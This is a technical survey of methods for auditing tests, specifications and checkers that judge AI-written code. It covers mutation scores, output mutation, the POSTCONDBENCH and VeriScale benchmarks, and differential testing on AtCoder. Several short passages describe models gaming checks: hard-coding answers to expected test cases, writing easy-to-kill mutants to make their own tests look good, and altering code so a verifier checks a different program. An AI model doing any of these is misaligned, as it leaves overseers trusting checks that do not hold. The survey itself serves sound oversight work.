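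Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Test vs Mutant*, cite both assumptions as their reason for changing only one line in each mutant. One of their examples is a charting library method that places blocks side by side in a container. An old version crashed if the left block was wider than the container. A model wrote 70 mutants of the repaired version. One replaced a call to `Math.max` with `Math.min`, and another removed the call, a one-line change that in effect brought the old bug back. The first set of tests missed both mutants. The system then wrote a test to kill them in which the left block was too wide, and that test also exposed the bug in the old version.

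The competent programmer hypothesis is less likely to hold for model-written programs. A model can misread the task and write fluent code for a different one, or it can hard-code answers to likely test cases. Such programs are far from correct, so a high mutation score is weak evidence that the tests would catch them.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), by René Just and colleagues, examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, even when code coverage was equal. For 73% of the faults, a test that revealed the fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. For the remaining 27%, the test that revealed the fault killed no additional standard mutants.

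Mike Papadakis and colleagues cast doubt on the correlation between mutation scores and fault detection in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). Larger test suites kill more mutants and find more faults, so the two can rise together without one predicting the other. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was weak, though the suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more faults than random ones. The researchers concluded that mutants are a good guide to improving tests but that the score is a poor predictor of how many faults the tests will catch. An overseer should therefore take each surviving mutant seriously but read little into the difference between scores of 80% and 85%.

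More recent experiments with language models support the use of mutants as a guide. Chang and colleagues had a model write tests for 50 real Java bugs and varied the feedback it received. The tests caught 27 of the bugs when the model received details of the surviving mutants, 17 when it received a list of lines that the tests hadn't run, and 13 without further rounds of improvement.

### Equivalent mutants

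The score formula requires the number of equivalent mutants, and no method can always find it. A tool that could always determine whether two programs behave identically could also determine whether any program Q eventually stops. It would compare a program that runs Q and then returns 0 with a mutant that returns 1 instead. These two are equivalent exactly when Q runs forever, because then neither returns anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

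People can still work out whether many individual mutants are equivalent to the original program, as with the bus fare. A kill by a correct test also shows that a mutant is not equivalent, because a test can only tell two programs apart if they behave differently. When a mutant survives, there may be no input that exposes it, or nobody may have looked hard enough to find one.

This uncertainty can make the score uninformative. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite an estimate that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. Suppose a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants. If 5 are equivalent, the score is 80/95, or 84%, and the 15 other survivors reveal gaps in the suite. If 20 are equivalent, the score is 100% and these mutants reveal no gaps.

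Researchers handle equivalent mutants in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats their share as negligible and leaves E out of the formula. That is reasonable when the share is small, and Chang and colleagues measured only 3.45% among their model's mutants. But equivalent mutants always survive, so they make up a larger share of the survivors that someone has to read than of all mutants. Leaving them in can only lower the score, so the result is a lower bound. Removing a mutant that only looks equivalent raises the score and hides a gap in the tests.

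Terki and colleagues kept a mutant only if the benchmark's official checker confirmed that it was wrong. An overseer auditing a new checker usually has no independent checker to confirm this.

### Mutants for a stated concern

Traditional tools make mutants by applying rules, without regard to what the program is for. Language models can make mutants with a particular kind of fault. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardening (ACH) system does this for privacy faults. An engineer describes the kind of fault in plain text, and the description may be incomplete or even contradict itself, according to Meta (2025). ACH then generates mutants of that kind that the existing tests miss, along with new tests to kill them.

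Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of program code) from seven of Meta's software platforms. It produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Meta ran a trial from October to December 2024, according to InfoQ (2026), and its engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. They judged 36% to be relevant to privacy, even though privacy was the stated concern.

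ACH also uses a language model to detect equivalent mutants. At first, 79% of the mutants it labelled equivalent were, and it found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Mislabelling a mutant wastes effort but doesn't let a useless test through, because ACH keeps a test only if it kills its mutant. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* points out that this rule avoids the equivalent mutant problem, since no test can kill an equivalent mutant. The rule works for ACH because its goal is to produce tests, but an auditor who wants a score still has to decide how to treat the surviving mutants.

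The plain-text description is the most useful part of ACH for an overseer. Someone who couldn't write the tests may still know that users must not see each other's messages, and can ask for mutants that break that rule.

Wang and colleagues tested how closely model-written mutants resemble real faults, using 1,991 real Java bugs. Their system, SMART, shows the model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 and trains it on mutants that behaved like real bugs. On average, 92.6% of the tests that revealed a real bug also killed at least one of SMART's mutants, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier model-based systems. But on the more complex of the two bug collections, bug-revealing tests killed only about 40% of SMART's mutants, so most of the mutants represented some fault other than the historical one.

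### Showing the model the tests

Most systems write mutants without seeing the tests, so they waste many on faults that the tests already catch. Kiele and colleagues gave a model the task description, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asked it for a version with one subtle bug that would pass every test but fail on other valid inputs.

They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (378), which come with an average of 7.7 and 3 tests per problem. A much larger set of tests, which the model didn't see, then judged whether a surviving mutant was really wrong. These are the results on HumanEval for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models, and for mutmut, a tool that makes mutants by rule:

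| Outcome | Meaning | Gemini, shown the tests | Gemini, not shown the tests | mutmut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Doesn't compile or runs out of time | 7 | 0 | 1,063 |
| Rejected | The existing tests kill it | 4 | 143 | 1,473 |
| Success | Passes the existing tests, fails the larger set | 144 | 20 | 126 |
| Undetected | Passes both sets | 9 | 1 | 179 |
| Total | | 164 | 164 | 2,841 |

On HumanEval, seeing the tests raised the success rate from 12.2% to 87.8%, compared with 4.4% for mutmut. On MBPP, it raised the rate from 23.0% to 79.1%, compared with 5.7% for mutmut. All five models did better when they saw the tests, though the weakest reached only 31.7% on HumanEval. The bugs were no subtler than those from the other methods, but the existing tests missed many more of them.

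A model that hasn't seen the tests can make up much of the difference by trial and error. When Kiele and colleagues reported each failure back to Gemini and allowed two more attempts, its success rate rose to 83.5% without the tests and 98.2% with them. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took longer than the mutation tool mutmut to produce each mutant, but it needed less time per confirmed fault on HumanEval (37 seconds, against 54 for mutmut).

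A mutation score depends heavily on how the mutants are generated. Among the HumanEval mutants that compiled and finished running, the same existing tests killed 83% of those from mutmut but fewer than 3% of those Gemini wrote after seeing the tests. Mutants written to evade a suite are useful for identifying its gaps, but the share it kills does not measure its general quality.

Kiele and colleagues also read the 65 mutants from Gemini's best setting that had passed the larger sets of tests. Of these, 9 were equivalent and 49 were real faults that the larger sets had missed. For example, in a problem that asks how many times a string contains a given substring, no test tried an empty substring. The other 7 mutants relied on gaps in the task description, such as a request to merge three dictionaries that didn't say which value to keep when two share a key. Only one person did the labelling,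 so the exact split is uncertain, but a mutant that passes a large test suite can still be faulty.

The problems are short and have few tests, so the success rates may not carry over to large projects with thorough tests. Outside a benchmark, there is also no larger test set to confirm a fault, so someone has to decide whether the survivor's behaviour is wrong.

### Handing the survivors to a critic

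*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how well a model can close the gaps in a test suite. The experiment's design and analysis were publicly preregistered before any paid run. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite, and mutmut made the mutants. The same model then acted as a critic, receiving the surviving mutants and writing tests to kill them. Each new test had to pass twice on the original program. The loop ended after four rounds, or earlier if no mutants survived or two rounds in a row killed no new ones.

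Otterson froze each initial suite before the critic started, to separate the critic's contribution from luck in the first draft. The experiment covered four Python modules, two of them from Otterson's own projects, with five initial suites for each. The critic killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with an uncertainty interval of 59% to 94%. The averages for the four modules ranged from 50% to 99%. Otterson did not remove equivalent mutants, so these figures are lower bounds.

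The initial suites varied widely in how many mutants they killed. On one module, suites written by the same model with the same instructions killed between 29 and 45 of 69 mutants. An overseer therefore has to score the suite they plan to use, rather than rely on the score of an earlier suite by the same model. In an earlier experiment, the suite for one of Otterson's projects killed none of 255 mutants because no test loaded the mutated module.

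The 78% describes mutants that the critic was shown. It doesn't measure how many other faults the new tests would catch, and a critic can kill a specific mutant with a very narrow test. Once the critic has seen the surviving mutants, the overseer needs fresh ones to measure the improved suite. Chang and colleagues' 50 Java bugs provide a better check because their system never saw the buggy versions. The number of bugs it caught rose from 13 to 27 when the model could improve its tests over several rounds.

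Otterson also tried a critic from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on the same frozen suites. On one module, ten mutants survived each initial suite. The Claude critic killed exactly five of them in every run, while the OpenAI critic killed all ten in four of the five runs. From the Claude critic's results alone, an overseer might have concluded that the other five mutants were equivalent.

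Over all four modules, the OpenAI critic's kill rate on the survivors was 18 percentage points higher than the Claude critic's, with an interval of 4 to 35. This was a pilot comparison, and much of the gap comes from a single run in which the Claude critic produced no usable tests because one reply broke the format rules and another hit the output-length limit. In the earlier experiment, an undetected output-length limit cut off the Claude critic's long replies and distorted the results much more. The first analysis strongly favored the OpenAI critic (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but after Otterson fixed the fault and repeated or excluded the affected runs, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

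### Who should write the mutants

The mutants in an audit shouldn't come from the model that wrote the tests. A test suite often misses a requirement because its author never thought of it, and the same author is unlikely to write a mutant that breaks that requirement. The omission that weakens the suite would then also keep its mutation score high. In Sion and April's study, the model never tested who owned a retry key, so it would have been unlikely to write a mutant that got the owner wrong. A model could also deliberately make its tests look good by writing mutants that are easy to kill.

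Otterson used mutmut because its fixed rules don't share the blind spots of any model in the experiment. In Chang and colleagues' system, by contrast, the same model writes both the tests and the mutants. According to Otterson, ACH also uses one model throughout.

There is even some evidence for using the model's own mutants. When Chang and colleagues replaced them with mutants from Major, a rule-based tool, the finished tests caught 23 of the 50 bugs instead of 27. The difference is small, and the experiment measured which mutants lead to better tests. An auditor needs to know which mutants give an accurate score, but neither this study nor Otterson's tested that. Chang and colleagues compared a model only with a rule-based tool, while Otterson varied who wrote the extra tests and kept the source of the mutants fixed. The case for independent mutants therefore rests mainly on the argument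 about shared blind spots.

An overseer can let the tests' author use its own mutants while it improves the suite, then audit the result with mutants from other sources. A rule-based tool gives a score that nobody has tailored to the suite. A model from another company that can read the tests can look for gaps that the tool's rules don't cover, and the overseer can describe faults that the specification rules out. It is best to report these results separately, since the same suite can do well on one set of mutants and badly on another.

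The overseer should also check where the mutants fall. When Chang and colleagues adapted their system to Python, the tests caught 7 of 12 real bugs. Many of the lines relevant to the bugs had no mutants, even though the tests ran those lines. After the researchers added mutants to lines that the tests ran but that had none, the number of bugs caught rose to 11.

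## Mutation analysis of specifications and postconditions

A postcondition states what must be true after a function runs. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, one postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. A precondition states what must be true beforehand, such as that the list isn't empty. Together they form a specification, which an overseer can audit with mutants in much the same way as a test suite.

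### Why a correct postcondition can be useless

Researchers usually call a postcondition correct if a correct program never violates it. To test this, some run the program on many inputs and check whether it ever violates the postcondition. Others use a verifier, which tries to prove that the program meets its specification on every input. The postcondition `true` passes both tests because nothing can violate it, but it also accepts every wrong output, so it is no better than a checker that always returns `True`.

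Such specifications are common. *Spec-Harness* covers 14,936 specifications of Java methods, most of them model-written, that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition at all. With one combination of model and prompt, the verifier accepted 255 outputs, all of which were the original method with nothing added. In another 5.6% of cases, the model had altered the code, so the verifier had checked a different program. An overseer should therefore compare the code before and after the model adds its specification.

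A precondition that excludes every valid input has the same effect as an empty postcondition. The postcondition applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition, so the specification accepts any result for a valid input. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, produced specifications that passed the verifier for 94% of the methods in one benchmark. But of the accepted specifications that had a postcondition, 91% had a precondition that excluded every valid input.

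### Completeness as a share of wrong behaviours

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, treat programs and specifications as sets of input-output pairs. ⟦P⟧ is the set of pairs that the program P can produce, and ⟦S⟧ is the set that the specification S admits. S admits a pair (x, y) if

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

The specification admits an input-output pair if the input x fails the precondition or the pair satisfies the postcondition. It is correct if it admits everything the program does (⟦P⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧) and complete if it admits only what the program does (⟦S⟧ ⊆ ⟦P⟧).

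There are usually far too many wrong pairs to try them all, so researchers take a sample and measure how much of it the specification rules out:

completeness score = wrong behaviours rejected / wrong behaviours tried

Like a test suite's mutation score, this measures a specification against what the program does, not against what people want from it.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the largest element of a list of natural numbers, or −1 if the list is empty. One possible specification has the precondition that the list has more than one element and the postcondition that the result is at least 0. The function always meets it. The table shows how this specification and three stronger ones handle four wrong outputs. The first three outputs are for the list [3,1,4,1,5], whose largest element is 5.

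| Specification | 14 (the sum) | 100 | 3 | 99 for an empty list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With more than one element, the result is at least 0 | admits | admits | admits | admits | 0/4 |
| With at least one element, the result is no smaller than any element | admits | admits | rejects | admits | 1/4 |
| As above, and the result is in the list | rejects | rejects | rejects | admits | 3/4 |
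| As above, and the result for an empty list is −1 | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 4/4 |

The non-negative specification admits 14, 100 and 3 because its postcondition is too weak, but it admits 99 because its precondition excludes the empty list. If the auditor had tried only negative numbers as wrong outputs for [3,1,4,1,5], the specification would have rejected them all and scored 100%.

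### Changing the output

The wrong pairs in the table come from output mutation, which keeps the input of a correct pair and changes the output. Huang and colleagues have a language model suggest inputs, then run the program on them to get the correct outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept. This gives an average of 10 to 13 wrong pairs per program, depending on the dataset.

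One of their examples is a function that checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The specification supplied with the program required only that a matching item exist whenever the function returns true. It rejected only two of eight wrong pairs because it allowed the function to return false even when there was a match. A published specification can therefore be a poor standard for judging new ones.

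*Spec-Harness* uses fixed rules to change outputs. For a whole number, it adds or subtracts 1 or 2, or substitutes 0. It starts from five correct pairs per method and makes up to five wrong outputs from each. A verifier then tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair, and also that it rejects it. Pairs for which neither proof succeeds don't count. This gives two scores:

PostCorr = correct pairs accepted / correct pairs decided

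PostComp = wrong pairs rejected / wrong pairs decided

The postcondition `true`, which accepts every output, scores 1 on PostCorr and 0 on PostComp, while one that rejects every output scores 0 and 1. Of the specifications the verifier had accepted, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 on PostCorr, but only 35.6% did so on both measures. Specifications with no postcondition or with altered code counted as zero on both.

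An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows why a completeness score needs a correctness score beside it. They trained a small model to write specifications, and rewarded it when a specification rejected wrong pairs, but only if the verifier had accepted that specification. When they removed that condition, the average rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the verifier accepted fewer of the model's specifications than before this training began.

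Coding agents can also use the two scores while they work. With access to *Spec-Harness*, OpenAI's Codex reached 0.75 on both scores for 75% of the methods in one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% in another, up from 25%. The researchers measured this on pairs the agent had not seen. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, and the verifier accepted fewer of its specifications, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

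Output mutation requires only some correct input-output pairs, so an overseer who can work out a few examples by hand could use it without a correct program. But it assumes that each input has only one correct output. If there are several, a mutated output may also be correct, and the test then penalizes a good specification for accepting it. *Spec-Harness* also checks only the value a method returns, so it can't show whether a specification forbids unwanted changes to other data.

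### Running mutated programs

The other approach is to mutate the program, run it with the postconditions attached, and see whether it violates any of them. Zhang and Zhai built POSTCONDBENCH on this idea. For a method m with mutants b₁ to b_q, a set of postconditions p is complete if

eval(m, p) = 1 and eval(b_h, p) = 0 for every h from 1 to q

Here eval is 1 if all the tests pass and every postcondition holds, and 0 if the program violates a postcondition. A run that fails for any other reason gets neither value. A set of postconditions that misses even one mutant is incomplete.

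The benchmark has 420 tasks, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects, with about 25 mutants per method. Some mutants come from rules and others from GPT-4o mini, which rewrites one line at a time. To make sure the mutants were wrong, the researchers kept only those that failed the project's own tests. This filter occasionally kept a correct mutant. For example, one method returns the points closest to a given location, and a mutant returned the right points in a different order. It failed because the project's test required a specific order, and the researchers removed it by hand.

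Every task is solvable, because a model or two experts wrote at least one complete set for it. The researchers dropped methods for which this was impractical, which removed 87 of 297 Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods. Some of these mainly print messages, which a postcondition can't observe. The results therefore leave out some of the behaviour that is hardest to specify.

Five models wrote postconditions from the code, from its description, or from both. These are the averages for a single attempt:

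| Model | Correct | Correct and complete | Share of correct sets that are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

GPT-5 did best on completeness, but its sets were complete on at most 17% of the Python tasks and 43% of the Java tasks. It was also the only model to have more than half of its correct sets be complete. Claude wrote the most correct sets, but two thirds of them missed at least one mutant. An overseer who chose between the two models by correctness alone would pick Claude, which wrote fewer complete sets.

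The figures are low partly because the definition is all-or-nothing. A set with an independent 95% chance of killing each of 25 mutants would kill them all only 28% of the time. The low figures are therefore not comparable with scores that count the share of mutants killed.

Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions by GPT-5 or Claude missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions put too few limits on the returned value, and in 16% they left part of an object's data unchecked. One method computes the distance between two points. Claude's postconditions required the result to be a decimal number, non-negative, and zero exactly when the points are the same. One mutant started its sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 when the points differed. For the points (0,0) and (3,4), it returns about 5.1 instead of 5, which satisfies all three conditions. The complete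 set added a postcondition that calculates the distance and compares it with the result.

More than half of the incorrect sets that the researchers sampled failed because the model had misused the specification language. When GPT-5 had both the code and the description, adding a short guide to the language raised its share of correct sets from 52% to 77% and its share of complete sets from 30% to 40%. The share of correct sets that were complete fell slightly, from 57% to 52%, so the guide helped the model write valid postconditions but not choose stronger ones.

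### When two sets of mutants disagree

Because POSTCONDBENCH uses two sources of mutants, Zhang and Zhai could check whether they lead to the same verdicts. They first used only the rule-based mutants and collected every set of postconditions that killed them all. They then ran these sets against the model-written mutants and counted how many failed to kill them all. They also did the reverse. The table gives the average failure rate over the models:

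| Language | What the model saw | Complete on rule-based mutants, failed on model-written ones | Complete on model-written mutants, failed on rule-based ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Code and description | 31.4% | 20.6% |
| Python | Code only | 24.3% | 11.0% |
| Python | Description only | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Java | Code and description | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| Java | Code only | 19.0% | 9.4% |
| Java | Description only | 20.3% | 7.0% |

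In several settings, about a fifth of the sets that looked complete were incomplete. The highest figure, 31.4%, is unreliable because the average gives each model equal weight, and the two weakest models had very few complete sets in Python. For GPT-5 and Claude, between 11% and 25% of the sets that passed the rule-based mutants failed on the model-written ones, and between 4% and 21% of those that passed the model-written mutants failed on the rule-based ones.

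In Java, the model-written mutants were clearly the harder test, but the rule-based ones were needed too. The choice of mutants also affects how the models compare. Without the model-written mutants, Claude's completeness rises from 20.7% to 29.4% and GPT-5's from 25.5% to 30.9%, so most of GPT-5's lead over Claude disappears. For Llama 4, removing the rule-based mutants makes more difference than removing the model-written ones.

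Zhang and Zhai also tested how stable the scores are when some mutants are missing. Removing a random half of the model-written mutants raised Claude's score by about one percentage point, while removing all of them raised it by almost nine. A random half still contains most of the kinds of mutant in the full set. A score can therefore be stable under random removal even though the full set lacks some kind of fault, and an auditor with only one source of mutants can't detect the missing kind by resampling.

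A verdict of "complete" thus means only that the mutants tested didn't expose a gap. Under the all-or-nothing definition, adding a third source of genuinely wrong mutants could lower the number of complete sets but never raise it, so the published figures are upper bounds.

An overseer can run the same cross-check on a batch of model-written specifications. If a fifth of those that pass one set of mutants fail on another, the first set was not enough. A failure rate near zero is more reassuring, provided the two sets contain different kinds of faults.

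### Comparing mutation scores with human judgement

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, compared a mutation score with human judgments of 20 model-written specifications. The score is the share of mutated programs that fail verification against the specification. Annotators labelled 8 specifications complete and 12 incomplete. The complete ones averaged 0.91 ± 0.08 and the incomplete ones 0.77 ± 0.19. Annotators also chose the more complete specification in each of the 66 possible pairs of incomplete ones, and their choices agreed well with the scores (Cohen's kappa of 0.72).

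The score is therefore better at ranking specifications than at deciding whether one is complete. The two groups overlap, so no cut-off would reliably separate them, and 20 specifications is a small sample. Equivalent mutants probably explain little of the overlap, since Le-Cong and colleagues found only 3 among the 232 mutants they inspected. The score also leaves out any specification that doesn't verify. CodeLlama-34B had a completeness of 100%, but only 0.1% of its specifications verified.

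In a larger comparison in *Spec-Harness*, two doctoral students rated 100 specifications. Le-Cong and colleagues' score was defined for 55 of these, and on those its rank correlation with the completeness ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for PostComp. But the postcondition rejected the mutant in only 27% of the cases that the score counted as detections. In the rest, the verifier ran out of time or failed to prove something else about the mutated code. An empty specification of one method therefore scored 0.09, although it ruled out nothing. An exact specification of the same method scored 0.94, because two of the 33 mutants were equivalent to the original code.

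### Wrong outputs that weak specifications accept

An auditor can make the wrong outputs harder to reject by building them from the weaknesses of existing specifications. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, did this for VERINA, the benchmark by Ye and colleagues in which models write both code and formal specifications. They built the new wrong outputs in three steps:

1. Several language models write specifications for each task.
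2. A stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, looks for weaknesses in these specifications and writes faulty programs that exploit them.
3. The researchers run the faulty programs on valid inputs. They keep an output only if it differs from the correct one and the model-written postcondition still accepts it.

If the stronger model can't find a weakness, the researchers delete a requirement from the benchmark's correct specification and look for wrong outputs that the weakened version accepts. Wrong outputs found this way have already passed a poor specification, whereas random ones are often so far from correct that even a poor specification rejects them.

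The enlarged benchmark has more than 83 times as many tests as the original. On the original, 68.8% of GPT-5.5's specifications passed every test of correctness and completeness, and on the enlarged version 44.4% did. Its score for writing code fell less, from 96.8% to 86.2%. All eight models tested scored lower on both tasks. A smaller version, with 14 times as many tests as the original, gave similar results.

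The larger set of tests also made the scores more certain. The evaluation software can't always determine whether a specification accepts a given output, so Bai and colleagues report a range. The low end counts undecided cases as failures, and the high end counts them as passes. For Claude Opus 4.7, the range was 64.6% to 77.8% on the original benchmark and 45.5% to 50.3% on the enlarged one. One likely reason is that a single clear failure settles the verdict on a specification, even if other tests remain undecided.

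The wrong outputs may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers also added correct pairs and invalid inputs and didn't measure each effect separately. The method needs a correct program and a correct precondition for every task, which an overseer auditing a new checker may not have. The new wrong outputs also reflect the weaknesses of the models that wrote the first specifications, so a model that makes different mistakes could still score too well.

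## Comparing independently written checkers

Differential testing means running two or more checkers on the same candidates and examining every candidate on which they disagree. An overseer who uses a planted output or a mutant has to establish whether it is wrong. With differential testing, the overseer can start without knowing which candidates are wrong, and has to work out the right verdict only for the disagreements, which may be a small part of the pool.

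### How the comparison works

1. A second author writes a checker from the task description, without seeing the existing one.
2. The overseer runs both checkers on the same candidates, which need no labels.
3. For each disagreement, the overseer works out the right verdict and which checker is at fault.
4. The author of the faulty checker repairs it, and the overseer repeats the comparison.

The faulty sorting checker from earlier, here called the order checker, tests only whether the output is in order. Suppose another model writes a tally checker, which compares the output's numbers with the input's but ignores their order. For the input [3,1,2], the order checker accepts ten of the 27 lists of three numbers between 1 and 3, and the tally checker accepts six. Only [1,2,3] passes both. The checkers disagree on 14 lists, such as [1,1,1], which only the order checker accepts, and [2,1,3],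 which only the tally checker accepts. An overseer who asks why the tally checker rejects [1,1,1] will discover that the order checker doesn't require the output to have the same numbers as the input.

Suppose the other model instead writes a checker that tests the length and whether `out == sorted(out)`. Its code looks different from the order checker's but has the same omission. The two checkers agree on all 27 lists, including nine wrong ones that both accept.

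When two checkers return different verdicts on a candidate, one of them must be wrong, unless the task description is ambiguous about whether the candidate is correct. Matching verdicts don't prove that the checkers are right, because they may share an error.

### An audit of AtCoder's tests

AtCoder, a Japanese site for programming contests, accepts a program if it passes a set of hidden tests. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, compared those official tests with new ones written by coding agents. They covered 106 problems and 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted, taking at most 200 per problem. Their procedure had four parts:

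- **New tests:** An agent received the problem statement and one accepted solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to expose wrong programs. It didn't see the official tests, the official verdicts or the programs under audit.
- **Expected outputs:** Eight independently written accepted solutions ran on each input, and their agreement set the expected output. The solution that the agent had seen was one of the eight.
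- **Disputes:** If the expected output was in doubt, a brute-force program settled the matter. Such a program tries every possibility, so it is slow but easy to get right.
- **Legal inputs:** A separate validator, which a model wrote from the problem statement alone, excluded inputs that the statement rules out. If a problem promises a graph without cycles, for example, a program that fails on a graph with a cycle has done nothing wrong.

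One of the five agents was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4. Its tests failed 746 accepted programs that the official tests had not caught giving a wrong answer or crashing. Xie and colleagues then looked for reasons to doubt each case:

| Reason for removing a program | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The official tests, when rerun, rejected it as too slow | 10 | 736 |
| The failure didn't repeat reliably | 7 | 729 |
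| The expected output was itself the outlier | 125 | 604 |
| The output differed only by rounding | 15 | 589 |

Xie and colleagues checked each flag by taking a majority vote among a sample of 80 accepted programs for the same problem. In 125 cases, the expected output was the outlier, because the majority agreed with the program that Codex's tests had failed rather than with the eight reference solutions. One problem accounted for 123 of these cases, and a vote among all 200 programs sampled for that problem confirmed them. If the researchers had trusted their own tests in all 729 repeatable disagreements, about one flag in five would have been false.

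The remaining 589 programs, 2.9% of those audited, came from 74 of the 106 problems. Of the 589, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. In a problem about repeated stretches of text, one accepted program answered 0 for the string "aa" when the correct answer was 1.

Each of the five agents' tests exposed between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they exposed 906. Codex missed 317 of these and was the only agent to find 130 others, so different authors did catch different errors. The overlap between auditors can also help estimate how many errors they all missed. The validator mattered even more here than the check on expected outputs. Using it, the researchers dropped 1,094 programs because every input that made them fail was illegal, although it removed none of the 589 that Codex exposed.

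Xie and colleagues then had a model write a fresh solution to each of the 74 problems, without seeing the expected outputs, and checked all 589 findings again, overturning none. But on one problem, the fresh solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the buggy programs, and only brute force showed that they were all wrong. One of the researchers also judged a sample of 203 of the 906 findings and upheld all 203.

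The new tests complement the official ones but don't replace them. The official tests, when rerun, caught 93.6% of 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, leaving out programs that were merely too slow. The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and random tests caught 82.7%. The official tests rejected 1,136 programs that Codex's tests missed.

An overseer auditing a new checker will seldom have eight accepted solutions, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't extended the method to tasks without them. The eight solutions also aren't fully independent of the tests under audit, because AtCoder had accepted them all. If the official tests were based on a misreading of the problem, solutions that shared it would pass and could outvote a correct one. An overseer can ask models to write the missing solutions, but then needs to know how often models make the same mistakes.

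### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose checkers A and B have false-acceptance rates of p_A and p_B. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a wrong candidate is

P(both accept) = p_A · p_B

Two checkers that each accept 10% of wrong candidates would then both accept only 1%, and a third such checker would reduce this to 0.1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes

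P(both accept) = p_A · p_B + ρ · √(p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B))

For two checkers that each accept 10% of wrong candidates, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Wrong candidates that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% |

If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker stops 45% of the wrong outputs that pass the first, compared with 90% if the errors are independent. An overseer can measure the rate at which wrong outputs pass both checkers by planting some and counting how many pass both, though the result depends on which outputs the overseer plants.

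Requiring every checker to accept a candidate also increases false rejections. If three checkers each reject 5% of correct candidates independently, together they will reject about 14%.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why errors coincide even when authors never communicate, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. Two authors who work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

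mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if the checkers failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above this value.

The same reasoning applies to checkers, with wrong candidates in place of inputs. Suppose 80% of wrong candidates are so easy that every checker rejects them, and each checker independently has a 50% chance of accepting any of the other 20%. Each checker then has a false-acceptance rate of 10%. Multiplying these rates would predict that two checkers both accept 1% of wrong candidates and three all accept 0.1%, but the actual figures are 5% and 2.5%. A misreading shared by every author is worse, because if it makes their checkers accept the same 10% of wrong candidates, even a hundred checkers will all accept that 10%.

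Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to authors who use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so joint failures can be rarer than they would be if failures were independent. The order checker and the tally checker are an extreme case because they have no failures in common. They accept 9 and 5 of the 26 wrong lists, respectively, so we would expect them to share one or two if their failures were independent. An overseer therefore gains more from adding a checker that works differently than from adding another of the same design.

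### Shared failures in programs

Engineers have studied independence since the 1980s because N-version programming relies on it. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities work from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

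In the Knight and Leveson experiment, each program version was extremely reliable individually, but two or more failed together on far more inputs than expected if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. In their later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they described independence as one aspect of N-version programming. Their result doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

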